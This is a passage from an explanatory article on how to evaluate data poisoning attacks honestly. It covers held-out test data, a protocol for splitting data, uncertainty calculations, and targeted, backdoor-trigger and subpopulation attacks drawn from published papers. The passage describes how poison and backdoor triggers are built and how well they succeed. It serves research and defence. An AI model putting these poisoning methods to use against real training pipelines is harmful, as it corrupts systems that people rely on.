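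Passing a test is convincing evidence for a defence only if the attacker knew the defence and made a serious effort to get around it. Otherwise, the defence may have passed because the attack was weak. Koh and colleagues started with filters that had stopped older attacks, which did not explicitly try to evade them. The same filters failed against attacks designed with them in mind.

A failure is ambiguous, because a single score cannot separate general harm from optimism.

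In the Enron results, giving the attacker the test emails can change whether the filters pass. If a defender had decided beforehand to accept an error of up to 20%, the filters would fail against the min-max attack with the test emails (23.7%) and pass without them (19.0%). An attacker with a separate validation set might land on either side of that limit, so someone would have to run that attack to find out. With a limit of 15%, the filters would clearly fail, because the KKT and min-max attacks both exceed it with or without the test emails. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* claims in its title that the defences broke. The second column of the Enron results supports that claim better than the headline figures do, because an attack that succeeds with the test emails might not succeed without them.

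Evaluators should report results for an attacker that optimises against the test set and for one that optimises against a separate validation set. The validation set should be the same size as the test set and come from the same source, because a smaller or less similar set would mix the effect of not knowing the test examples with the effect of having worse data. Both attackers should have the same budget, knowledge of the defence and computing time, and the evaluator should score them on the same test examples.

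The report should also state which files each attacker read, since the usual labels are unreliable. For instance, Lu and colleagues cite Koh and colleagues' work as an example of a "training-only" attack, even though its attacker sees the test set.

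## How should data be divided and models trained for an independent evaluation?

Even when the test file is withheld from the attacker, an evaluation is not independent if information about the test examples reaches the attacker or the victim another way. This can happen through a duplicated image, a setting that someone adjusted after seeing earlier test results, or a training run that stopped when test accuracy looked best. The protocol below addresses these leaks in the order they arise.

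1. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates before dividing the data. Otherwise a copy of a test email can end up in the attacker's validation set, and the attacker optimises against that email without opening the test file. Close relatives, such as fifty versions of one spam message, should all go into the same part.
2. Seal the test set. One person or program holds it and computes nothing on it until the attack and the training procedure are final. This stops researchers from gradually adapting to the test set over many experiments.
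3. Divide the remaining data into the victim's training set, the attacker's validation set and the victim's model-selection set, with no example in more than one of them. If the victim trains on the attacker's validation examples, it learns their correct labels, and the attacker's score becomes a poor guide to new data. If the victim uses them to choose a model, the two sides push the same scores in opposite directions.
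4. Tune the attack on the attacker's validation set alone, including its step size, its starting images and the choice between algorithms. Each setting chosen by test damage would fit the attack a little more closely to the test set.
5. Freeze the poison. Save the file and record a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. Nobody can then try several poisons on the test set and report the most damaging.
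6. Train the victim from scratch on the clean training set plus the poison, several times, with new random seeds (the numbers that fix the initial parameters and the order of the examples). This prevents the evaluator from crediting the attack with damage that depends on one particular training run.
7. Train a clean control by the same procedure, with as many runs and the same rule for choosing settings. Otherwise the evaluator counts differences in training as damage.
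8. Score every model once on the test set and report the damage with its uncertainty. Scoring once prevents anyone from rerunning the experiment until the figure looks good, and the uncertainty shows whether noise could explain the result.

A few duplicates have a limited effect on the measurement. If 5% of the test examples had copies in the attacker's validation set, and the attack raised the error on those by 10 points more than on the others, the measured damage would be half a point too high. That excess is negligible for an attack that raises the error by 20 points, but several published attacks on neural networks raise it by less than half a point.

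The test set of a public benchmark is hard to keep from an attacker because everyone already has the file. An evaluator can instead hold out a new test set from the training file before starting, which leaves less data for training.

### Retraining from scratch

An optimised attack usually uses a working model in place of the victim's model while the attacker adjusts the poison. In the attack that Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, the working model starts from parameters fitted to clean data and takes 20 training steps for each change to the poison. It is therefore trained on many intermediate versions of the poison, whereas the victim's model is trained only on the final one. For this reason, the working model's accuracy does not measure the damage to the victim's model.

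*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) gives an example of how much an attack's measured damage can depend on which network is scored. Its attack, Gradient Cancelling, first changes a trained network's parameters directly until the network classifies badly, then searches for poison that would lead ordinary training to those same parameters. On MNIST, the altered small network was 20.03 percentage points less accurate than the clean one, but a network retrained from scratch with 3% poison lost only 6.10 points. An evaluator who scored the altered network would have reported more than three times the damage that the poison did.

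New seeds matter because an attacker can fit the poison to one starting point. When Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) attacked a neural network in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, they guarded against this by drawing new initial parameters every time they updated the poison. Gradient Cancelling's evaluation retrained the victim with the same seed for every attack, which makes the comparison between attacks less noisy but does not show how much the result depends on that seed.

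Changing the victim's architecture is a different test, because it also changes what the attacker knows. Lu and colleagues found that poison made for their small network lowered its accuracy by 1.50 points. Poison made for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, lowered the same network's accuracy by only 0.12 points, while poison made for a convolutional network, a type designed for images, lowered it by 1.47. An evaluator should vary the seed in every experiment, but the architecture only to test an attacker who doesn't know it.

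Adding poison enlarges the training set, so the victim makes more parameter updates in each epoch, or pass through the data, than the clean control does. A second control, trained with the same number of extra clean examples, would show whether the additional updates affect the result. They probably don't at a 3% budget. When Lu and colleagues replaced clean images with poison, Gradient Cancelling's damage to the small network was 6.35 points, compared with 6.10 when they added the poison instead. The second control is more useful at a 100% budget, where the poisoned training set is twice the size of the clean one.

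### A worked example from 2022

In their 2022 benchmark, Lu and colleagues split MNIST and CIFAR-10 70/30 into training and validation sets. This gave 42,000 training and 18,000 validation images for MNIST, and 35,000 and 15,000 for CIFAR-10. They kept another 10,000 images from each dataset for testing. The attacker's budget was 3% of the training images, which allowed 1,260 poisoned images on MNIST and 1,050 on CIFAR-10.

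The table compares the paper's own gradient-based attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), with older attacks. MetaPoison is a targeted attack that the paper adapted to lower overall accuracy, and ResNet-18 is a deeper image classifier. The last two columns are recalculated from the printed accuracies, and the final column treats the clean and poisoned scores as independent.

| Victim | Attack | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy | Printed drop | Recalculated drop | Drop in standard errors |
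|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | Back-gradient | 98.04% | 97.67% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.8 |
| Small network, MNIST | TGDA | 98.04% | 96.54% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 6.5 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | Improved min-max | 99.13% | 99.05% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | Back-gradient | 99.13% | 99.02% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | TGDA | 99.13% | 98.02% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 6.6 |
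| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | MetaPoison | 69.44% | 68.14% | 1.13 | 1.30 | 2.0 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | TGDA | 69.44% | 65.15% | 4.29 | 4.29 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MetaPoison | 94.95% | 92.90% | 2.05 | 2.05 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TGDA | 94.95% | 89.41% | 5.54 | 5.54 | 14.7 |

Three printed drops do not match the printed accuracies. Two of the errors are trivial, but the third moves a result across the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. MetaPoison's drop on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network is 1.7 standard errors as printed and 2.0 when recalculated. The 2023 paper by Lu and colleagues also gives Gradient Cancelling's damage to logistic regression as 22.97 points in some tables and 22.79 in others. Readers can check such figures when researchers publish each model's prediction for every test image.

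The 2022 experiment follows the most important parts of the protocol. It keeps the test images from the attack and retrains the victim from scratch with the clean model's settings. The test images may still have influenced the choice of algorithm, because Lu and colleagues chose TGDA over two related algorithms after it did best in preliminary experiments, and they don't state which images they used for the comparison. Even if they used the test set, picking the best of three equally good algorithms would add only about 0.15 points by chance to the 1.50 points on the small network. They also did not choose the attack's settings to maximise the headline figure. Twenty attacker steps for each training step would have raised the 1.50 to 1.71, but they kept a setting that needed a tenth of the computation.

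### Training-set size and held-out testing

Muñoz-González and colleagues had reported that the back-gradient attack was strong on 1,000 MNIST training images, but it caused a drop of only 0.37 points on the full dataset. Held-out testing cannot explain the difference between the two papers, because the original experiments already used separate validation and test examples.

The size of the training set is a better candidate, since this attack was one of two that weakened on larger sets at a fixed 3% budget. But Lu and colleagues showed this only on a simpler task, distinguishing 1s from 7s, and the full experiment also changed other things, including the network. The attack took 239 hours against the small network, and such a slow search may have stopped far from the strongest poison.

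Their study reports only test accuracy, so it does not isolate the effect of held-out testing. To separate that effect from the effect of training set size, an evaluator could run the same attack on 1,000 and on 42,000 training images, with the same network and percentage of poison, and measure the optimism at each size. The change in held-out damage between the two sizes shows how much harder the larger set is to poison.

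### Do the attacker's images return to the victim's training set?

Lu and colleagues use one symbol for the 42,000 training images. They describe training the clean model on that set and retraining on the same set plus the poison. The 18,000 validation images belong to a different set.

Other details leave it unclear whether the victim trained on the validation images. The 2022 paper recommends attacking "the complete training set", and in the 2023 paper Lu and colleagues describe a batch the size of the "entire training set (60000)", although they also report a 70/30 split. Neither phrase proves that it did, but their published code could settle the question.

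If the validation images were returned to the training set, the test accuracies would still come from held-out examples, but their interpretation would change. The 1,260 poisoned images would equal 2.1% of 60,000 clean images instead of 3% of 42,000. Researchers also couldn't use the validation images to estimate optimism, because the victim would have trained on their labels. The worst case would be comparing a clean control trained on all 60,000 images with a poisoned model trained on 42,000 plus the poison, since the drop in accuracy would include the effect of losing 18,000 clean images. A paper should therefore state, for each accuracy, exactly how many clean examples the model was trained on.

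### How uncertain is an accuracy drop?

For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, each tested on its own random sample of n images, the standard error of the difference is:

```
SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )
```

With accuracies of 98.04% and 97.67% on 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference is 0.205 points. The back-gradient attack's drop of 0.37 points is 1.8 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.77, so the result is compatible with no damage. The data still support the claim that TGDA is stronger, because the gap of 1.13 points between the two attacks is 4.8 times its own standard error.

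This formula is usually too cautious, because both models see the same test images and tend to miss the same difficult ones. A paired calculation looks only at the images on which they disagree. Let b be the number that only the poisoned model gets wrong and c the number that only the clean model gets wrong:

```
damage = (b − c) / n          SE ≈ √(b + c) / n
```

The clean network missed 196 images and the poisoned one missed 233. If they missed 120 of the same images, then b is 113, c is 76, and the standard error falls to 0.137 points, so the same drop becomes 2.7 standard errors. With less overlap, the drop would stay close to 1.8 standard errors. Lu and colleagues do not report the overlap, so readers cannot tell which figure is right.

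Both formulas treat the two trained models as fixed, but training with another seed would have produced different ones. Across three runs of TGDA, Lu and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.02 points on the small MNIST network and 0.03 on ResNet-18. The unpaired sampling errors for those drops are 0.23 and 0.38 points, more than ten times as large. The three runs used the same test images, so their spread doesn't measure how the drop would vary on other images. The paper gives no spread for the older MNIST attacks. Repeating one of them would have taken a long time, since the back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, against the convolutional network.

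The clean control also has a random error, which affects the measured drop for every attack compared with it. The 2022 and 2023 papers report identical clean accuracies for the four models they share. If one of these clean networks scored 0.1 points above a typical run, every drop for that network in both papers is 0.1 points too large.

In the 2022 paper, the convolutional network's accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55% after the min-max attack. This gain of 3.7 unpaired standard errors suggests that test-set sampling is not the only cause. The extra images may have helped the network, or the two training runs may have differed in some other way. Several runs of both models, plus the control with extra clean images, would help distinguish these explanations.

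An evaluator can combine the sources of uncertainty with a bootstrap, which means repeatedly resampling the test images and training runs at random with replacement, recalculating the damage each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This works poorly with three runs, which are too few to estimate reliably how much the results vary. Retraining on the same poison shows how reliably that poison works, but to make a claim about the attack method, the evaluator has to divide the data again and generate new poison for each run. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do this with ten random divisions into training and validation data, while keeping the test set fixed.

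Small test sets can make the effects of even simple attacks hard to measure. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 training images random wrong labels and tested on 2,000 clean images, with one fixed seed. For logistic regression on MNIST, 20% wrong labels lowered accuracy by 7.05 points, or 6.6 unpaired standard errors. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the drops on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing images) were between 0.20 and 0.75 points, about one standard error or less. On Fashion-MNIST, the random forest's drop shrank from 0.70 to 0.20 points as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 20%, a pattern that noise could easily produce. The results support the conclusion that random forests lost little accuracy, but they don't support a ranking of the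 three poisoning levels.

Evaluators can calculate in advance how many test examples they need. An unpaired test needs about 14,000 images, more than the MNIST test file contains, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 98% to 97.5% at the usual 5% significance level. A paired test needs fewer if the models share many errors.

### When the victim tunes its model

If the victim uses the test set to choose settings or decide when to stop training, the reported damage will usually be too low.

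Suppose the victim checks test accuracy after each of 100 epochs and keeps the best model. Suppose also that accuracy varies between epochs with a standard deviation of 0.1 points for the clean model and 0.5 points for the poisoned one. If epochs were independent, the best accuracy would be about 0.25 points above average for the clean model and 1.25 points above average for the poisoned one, so the measured damage would shrink by 1 point. The real effect would be smaller because successive epochs are not independent. Part of the gain may also be genuine, since some epochs do produce better models, but a real victim would have to find them with its own selection data.

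Lu and colleagues avoided this leak by training every MNIST model for 100 epochs with the same learning rate. But fixed settings don't show what happens when a victim adjusts to the poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied that case with L2 regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. A stronger penalty makes the model less sensitive to individual training examples, including poisoned ones, but too strong a penalty prevents the model from learning the task.

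In their set-up, the defender has a small, trusted validation set and picks the penalty strength, λ, that gives the lowest loss on it. The attacker knows everything about the system and maximises the loss on that same set:

```
min over λ,  max over D_p    L(D_val, w*)
where w* minimises the regularised loss on the poisoned training set
```

D_val is the shared validation set. As before, D_p is the poison and w* is the trained model. The procedure alternates between updating the poison and updating the penalty, so the attacker takes the defender's response into account.

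The experiments used three two-class image tasks, each with 512 training examples, 171 validation examples and a separate test set of 600 to 2,000 examples. Poisoned examples replaced up to 85 of the training examples (16.6%). When the penalty strength λ was very low, or was chosen on clean data and then kept fixed, the attack sharply raised logistic regression's test error. A very high λ limited the damage but gave a poor model even without an attack. When the defender could choose λ again as the amount of poison increased, it chose higher values, and the test error rose only moderately before levelling off.

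Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks which held such settings fixed gave an overly pessimistic view of regularised models. This is convincing for a victim with trusted selection data. The experiments do not cover a victim who instead sets aside part of the incoming data. That victim's selection set will usually contain some poison too, which may lead them to choose the wrong penalty.

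The attacker chooses poison to raise the loss on D_val, and the defender chooses λ to lower it, so the validation loss reflects both choices. On MNIST, the attacker could adjust up to 85 × 784, or 66,640, pixel values to raise the loss on 171 images, which gave it a lot of freedom to fit that sample. The poison started as mislabelled copies of validation images, so the defender was choosing λ on the correctly labelled originals. This may have made the poison easier to counter than if the defender had used unrelated selection data.

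The separate test set keeps both kinds of fitting out of the reported error, but it cannot measure how the attack would have performed if the attacker had not seen the defender's data. To measure that, an evaluator would repeat the attack after giving the attacker a different validation set of the same size and origin. In both versions, the evaluator should use the same rule to choose settings for the clean and poisoned models, even if the rule produces different values. Reusing the clean model's penalty for the poisoned model would recreate the fixed setting that exaggerated the damage.

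### How attacks since 2023 divide their data

The main indiscriminate attacks published since the 2022 benchmark report damage on separate test data. For Gradient Cancelling, Lu and colleagues kept the 70/30 split on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used the existing 10,000 validation images of TinyImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs. They state that they built the badly performing target models without using the test set, and used the validation sets to decide how far to change the parameters. An appendix describes a target's strength by its drop in test accuracy, which would leak test information into the attack if they had chosen targets that way. Even so, the accuracy drops are so large that choosing among a few targets would change the results little.

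At a 3% budget, Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy by 6.10 points on the small MNIST network, 9.55 on the convolutional one and 13.73 on ResNet-18, compared with 1.50, 1.11 and 5.54 for TGDA. These figures are for poison whose pixel values could fall outside the range of the clean images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to that range, Gradient Cancelling's two MNIST drops shrank to 3.25 and 5.87 points. The clipped figures are more relevant to an attacker who has to submit ordinary image files, which cannot store such extreme values.

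Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, attacked a victim who trains only a final linear layer on top of an unchanged pre-trained network. The attack is designed to maximise the loss on a clean validation set from the same distribution as the training data. With 3% poison, accuracy fell by 29.54 points when the final layer was trained on the same dataset as the pre-trained network, and by 39.35 points when it was trained on a new one. The poisoned images were unrecognisable. When the researchers required them to stay close to real images, the same attack reduced accuracy by only 2.50 and 4.40 points, respectively. Using a pre-trained network also means its training data must be checked for duplicates, because the network may have learned from images that later appear in the test set.

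Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, consider an attacker who can make small, hard-to-see changes to part of the training data. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture or the remaining clean training data, and substitutes other clean data from the same distribution. They report accuracy drops of more than 30% on clean test images, but the attacker may alter a large share of the training set, so this is not comparable with a result from poisoning 3% of it.

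| Work | Budget | Clean data the attack uses | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 2023 | 3% added | Training set and separate validation images | 13.73 points on ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | 3% added | Training set and separate validation images | 29.54 and 39.35 points; 2.50 and 4.40 with realistic-looking poison |
| *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, 2025 | 2.5% altered | Training set and 10,000 validation images | About 14 points on CIFAR-10 |
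| Yu and Sakuma, 2025 | Part of the training set altered | The attacker's own data and similar extra data | More than 30% |

These figures are not directly comparable, even though they were measured on held-out data. Gradient Cancelling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points in its own paper but lowered accuracy by less than one point in the 2025 metagradient comparison, which also used CIFAR-10 and a similar budget. Limits on pixel values may explain part of the gap, since clipping removed roughly 40–50% of the damage on MNIST, but the victim models and training procedures may also have differed. To find out, someone would have to run both attacks on the same victim model, with the same limits on the poison and the same data split.

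## What does held-out testing mean for attacks on one input or with a trigger?

A targeted attacker may optimise the poison on the same input that the evaluator will test. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who wants a luggage classifier to pass one bag as safe. If the classifier receives the exact image that the attacker used, no other input matters, as with the fixed archive of documents.

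Success on one image of one bag supports only a narrow claim, though. The victim usually trains a different model from the one the attacker used to build the poison, and the real bag may reach the scanner at another angle. Researchers also want to know whether the method would work on other bags. Testing these wider claims requires a different model, new images of the same bag, and other bags, respectively.

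| Claim | What the attack must not have used |
|---|---|
| The poison works on the victim's model | The victim's random seed, and its architecture if a real attacker would not know it |
| The method works on other targets | The targets in the final test |
| The poison works on an object or a question, however it appears | The test images of that object, or the test wordings of that question |
| The trigger works on any input | The inputs that carry the trigger in the test |
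| The poison harms a whole group | The group members in the test |

### A new seed and a new architecture

Targeted attacks usually need a model as well as a target. *Witches' Brew* alters training images so that training on them moves a network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. It computes both directions on the attacker's working model. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, alter a few images so that the average of their internal representations in the working model is close to the target's. A final layer trained to label those images as ships will then tend to label the target as a ship too. Either kind of poison may be more effective on the working model than on the victim's.

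Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, measured how much this matters for the attacks of the time. Earlier researchers had tested those attacks in ways too different for the results to be compared. In the new benchmark, they ran 100 trials per test on CIFAR-10. For each trial, they randomly chose one test image as the target and selected at random which training images the attacker could alter. They used the same selections for every attack. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

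In the transfer-learning test, the victim took a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and trained only a new final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In white-box trials, the attacker had the victim's exact pre-trained network. In black-box trials, the victim used one of two other architectures. In a separate test, the victim trained a whole network from random parameters on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. The attacker used a ResNet-18 as its working model throughout.

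| Attack | Victim's network | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, final layer only | The attacker's own pre-trained network | 85.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope, final layer only | Two unseen architectures, averaged | 8.5% |
| Witches' Brew, trained from scratch | ResNet-18 with a new seed | 45% |
| Witches' Brew, trained from scratch | MobileNetV2 | 25% |
| Witches' Brew, trained from scratch | VGG11 | 8% |

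The 85.0% is like a score on the attacker's own validation set, because the attacker fits the poison to one network's features and the evaluator tests it on those same features. The other rows remove that advantage, but in all five rows the evaluator scores the same target image the attacker had. The other rows therefore test whether the poison still works when the victim model changes, but not whether it works on new data. A poison that works on every architecture could still fail on a second photograph of the target.

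An attacker can prepare for several architectures at once. When Geiping and colleagues repeated the from-scratch test with six working models, two of each architecture, the success rate on VGG11 rose from 8% to 35%. VGG11 was now among the working models, so this result shows that the poison can still work when VGG11 is trained from a new seed, but not that it transfers to an unknown architecture. To test that, an evaluator has to leave the victim's architecture out of the attacker's set.

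The working model's training data can also affect whether an attack succeeds. In most of their experiments, Aghakhani and colleagues let the attacker train working models on the same images used to pre-train the victim's network. When the two sets of images did not overlap, only 20–25% of attacks succeeded, even though both sets came from CIFAR-10.

### New targets, and enough of them

Witches' Brew's 45% means 45 successes in 100 trials. If the trials are independent, the uncertainty is:

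```
SE = √( 0.45 × 0.55 / 100 ) ≈ 0.05
95% interval ≈ 0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or about 35% to 55%
```

Fewer trials make a measured success rate less certain. The benchmark's from-scratch test on TinyImageNet had only 25 trials, and Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of them (44%) and Witches' Brew in 8 (32%). Aghakhani and colleagues cite this as a 12% lead for their attack, Bullseye Polytope, but the difference of three successes is less than one standard error.

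Evaluators should treat the number of targets as the sample size, because repeated training runs on one target are not independent. Geiping and colleagues drew ten random targets for each experiment, made one poisoned dataset per target and trained eight new victim models on each dataset. On a small convolutional network, the attack succeeded in 86.25% of the 80 runs. Treating the runs as independent would give a standard error of 3.9 points. Geiping and colleagues calculated it from the ten target averages and got 9.4 points, so the 80 runs gave about as much precision as 13 independent ones.

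The final targets should also be new to the researchers, who could otherwise tune the method to them. On CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues used one set of random seeds to pick targets for tuning and another to pick targets for the reported results. They encourage later researchers to draw new targets, since researchers could also overfit to a published list.

Some older papers tested a single pair of classes, such as trying to make the model classify frogs as ships. This can bias the result in either direction. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 47.25% of frog-to-ship attacks but 40.83% of attacks across all 90 pairs of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that an older attack called feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair and 92% on random pairs.

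### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate over random targets can hide large differences between them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used the Witches' Brew method to try to make models misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes as each of the nine other classes. For each of these 900 attacks, they poisoned 1% of the training data and trained eight victim models. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded on all eight models, while 17.44% succeeded on fewer than 40% of the models.

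Chance cannot explain that spread. If every attack had a true success rate of 78.94%, about 15% would succeed all eight times, and only about 1% would succeed three times or fewer.

Xu and colleagues propose four ways to predict a target's difficulty without running an attack:

- **Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA)** is the share of clean training checkpoints that classify the target correctly. On CIFAR-10 they trained 100 networks for 40 epochs each, which gives 4,000 checkpoints. A high EPA should mean a hard target.
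- **Dominant prediction score** is the share of those checkpoints that agree on the most common label, so it doesn't require the true one.
- **Poisoning distance** is the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean model give the attacker's label.
- **The budget lower bound** estimates the least poison that could lead training to the parameters reached by that step. It uses a theorem from Lu and colleagues' 2023 paper.

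The paper tested EPA with 72,000 attack trials on the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each CIFAR-10 class. For planes, the attack succeeded in 47.28% of trials on high-EPA images and 93.83% on low-EPA ones. The gap was small for some other classes at this budget. In a smaller experiment on dogs, 1% poison gave success rates of 96% on high-EPA images and 99% on low-EPA ones, while 0.1% poison gave 26% and 66%. The other two measures also account for the attacker's chosen label. In eight of the ten target classes, both were higher on average for the hardest label than for the easiest.

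These comparisons use the extremes of the ranking. Across 200 randomly chosen plane images, EPA had a correlation of only −0.144 with the success of Witches' Brew, or about 2% of the variance. The correlation was −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, EPA did not consistently predict difficulty, and in one test the low-EPA images were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to underfitting, since TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class. EPA can identify groups of hard and easy targets on CIFAR-10, but it is a poor guide to a single image's risk from Witches' Brew.

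Some low-EPA images are also easy targets because the clean model already gives them the attacker's label. This happened in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and attacker's label. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations before comparing labels, but the 72,000 trials cover all 9,000, so part of the 94% may have needed no poison. An evaluator can correct for this by training clean controls and subtracting the rate at which they give the attacker's label.

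Choosing targets by difficulty changes what the success rate estimates. Random targets give the average for an attacker who has no influence over which input matters, such as the owner of one bag, who may have a hard target. Someone with twenty forged invoices who needs only one accepted can choose the easiest, so the average understates that risk. Xu and colleagues advise evaluators to report success on the hardest targets as a worst case. This is the worst case for the attacker, so it is a good test of a claim that an attack is powerful. To show that a defence is safe, evaluators need to test it on the easiest targets, which Xu and colleagues recommend protecting first.

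Ranking targets by attack success inflates the result. With eight runs per target, a target with a true success rate of 75% has a 10% chance of a perfect score, so a list of the "most vulnerable" targets will include some that scored well by chance. The evaluator should train new victim models for the selected targets before reporting their success rate. Ranking by EPA avoids this inflation because it uses only clean models.

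### Another photograph of the same object

If the attacker cares about a physical object, the victim will rarely receive the exact image the attacker used. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the effect of a changed image by flipping the target image horizontally after the attacker had made the poison. The success rate fell from 92% to 7% for feature collision and from 88% to 40% for convex polytope, the predecessor of Bullseye Polytope.

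They regard a flip as a mild change, so they expect real photographs to reduce success further. But they trained these victim networks without flipped copies of the training images, which many developers routinely add. A network trained with such copies would respond more similarly to an image and its flipped version, so flipping might reduce the attack's success less.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested real changes of angle, using images of cars turning through 360 degrees in steps of 3–4 degrees. They attacked the 14 cars that the clean models classified with over 90% accuracy. They optimised the attack on one or more evenly spaced views of a car and evaluated it on the remaining views. When the victim trained only the final layer, using five views instead of one raised the success rate on unseen images by over 16 percentage points, to 49.56%, with five poisoned images in both cases.

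This is held-out testing in the ordinary sense, with a single car as the population. But some unseen views are only 3–4 degrees from a chosen view, so they are near-duplicates. Reporting success separately for views far from any chosen one would show how well the attack works from new angles. Testing it under new lighting or against new backgrounds would require new photographs. For a language model, the corresponding test uses new wordings of the target question.

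### Triggers on unseen inputs

In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the trigger, so the evaluator should keep the trigger fixed and test it on new inputs. Some attacks use inputs with the trigger to build the poison. For instance, the hidden-trigger attack in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark pastes a small patch onto training images and makes the poison resemble the patched images. The evaluator should therefore paste the patch onto test images that the attack has not used and that don't already belong to the class the attacker wants.

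Two more measurements show whether a high success rate comes from the backdoor. The evaluator should run the same patched images through a clean model, because a large patch can cover enough of an object to cause errors by itself. The evaluator should also measure both models' accuracy on the images without the patch, because a model that gave every image the attacker's label would have a perfect success rate with the trigger but be useless.

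A backdoor attack's measured success rate applies only to the trigger tested. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments on images of 32 × 32 pixels, the hidden-trigger attack succeeded 20% of the time with a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, 33% with 5 × 5 and 69% with 8 × 8. Another backdoor attack succeeded 86% of the time with its original patch design and 2% with a different design of the same size. Xu and colleagues leave backdoors out of their study because the difficulty of the attack depends largely on the trigger. To claim that a method works with triggers in general, a researcher should draw new triggers after tuning, as they would draw new targets.

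### When the target is a group

A subpopulation attack aims to raise the error on one kind of input, such as images of green cars, without affecting other inputs. According to *Fragile Giants* (2024), it differs from a targeted attack because the attacker aims at a distribution and does not know the exact target examples. The evaluator must therefore measure damage on group members the attacker has not seen.

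Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, criticise an earlier attack on green cars for omitting this step. In their own experiments they divide the data into separate training, auxiliary and test sets, and give the attacker only the auxiliary set. On CIFAR-10 these sets have 25,000, 25,000 and 10,000 images. The attacker trains a working model on the auxiliary images, sorts them into 100 clusters by the model's internal representation, and picks a cluster. The poison consists of auxiliary images from that cluster with a wrong label. Jagielski and colleagues then report two quantities from the test set:

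```
target damage     = (error of poisoned model − error of clean model) on group members
collateral damage = the same difference on all other examples
```

Target damage to a large image network was 73.8 points for the worst-hit group when the number of poisoned images equalled the group's size. It averaged 61.6 points over the five worst-hit groups and 51.8 over the ten worst-hit. Collateral damage averaged 1.3 points over the five worst-hit groups.

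The attacker never saw the test images, but Jagielski and colleagues picked the worst groups by their damage on those images, which somewhat overstates the damage. With 100 clusters, a group has about 100 test images on average, and the standard error of its damage is about 6 points. If all the groups were equally vulnerable, the worst of 100 would still appear about 15 points worse than average. The real groups probably differ a lot, so the overstatement is likely to be smaller than that. Choosing the worst groups on half of the test images and reporting damage on the other half would remove it.

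These attacks still depended on the victim model, despite their data independence. When the attacker formed the clusters with a different architecture from the victim's, average damage to the worst five groups fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points.

Jagielski and colleagues also used their clusters to choose targets for Witches' Brew. With 30 targets from one cluster, the attack changed the model's predictions for 13.4% of them on average, compared with 7.2% for 30 random images from one class. This shows that similar targets are easier to attack together. Because both figures cover only the 30 images the attacker targeted, they don't show that the attack would affect other images in the cluster.

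Some groups are harder to attack than others, as is true of single images. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, attacked 4,338 demographic groups in a census dataset, where a linear classifier predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. They defined difficulty as the smallest amount of poison, relative to the clean data, that makes the model misclassify half the group. They excluded 1,602 groups for which the clean model already did so. Difficulty varied widely among the other 2,736, and neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted difficulty well. The best predictor was how much the loss on all the clean data must rise for a model to misclassify the group.

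Their main attack adds poison until the model misclassifies half of the group's test examples, so the stopping point depends on the test set. If the poison happens to work unusually well on those examples, the attack can stop early and underestimate how much poison the wider group requires. An evaluator could avoid this by using auxiliary members of the group to decide when to stop, and using the test members only to check whether the finished poison reaches the 50% goal.

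## Can a clean reference set stand in for the data the attacker targets?

Attackers and evaluators both use substitute data. A spammer who wants next month's email misfiled cannot collect that email yet, so the spammer optimises the poison on similar messages. A company that suspects poisoning does not know which messages the spammer is targeting, so it tests its filter on messages it trusts. The company's task is harder because it has to measure the harm accurately with its substitute, while the spammer only has to steer the poison towards something harmful.

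### Optimising on similar data

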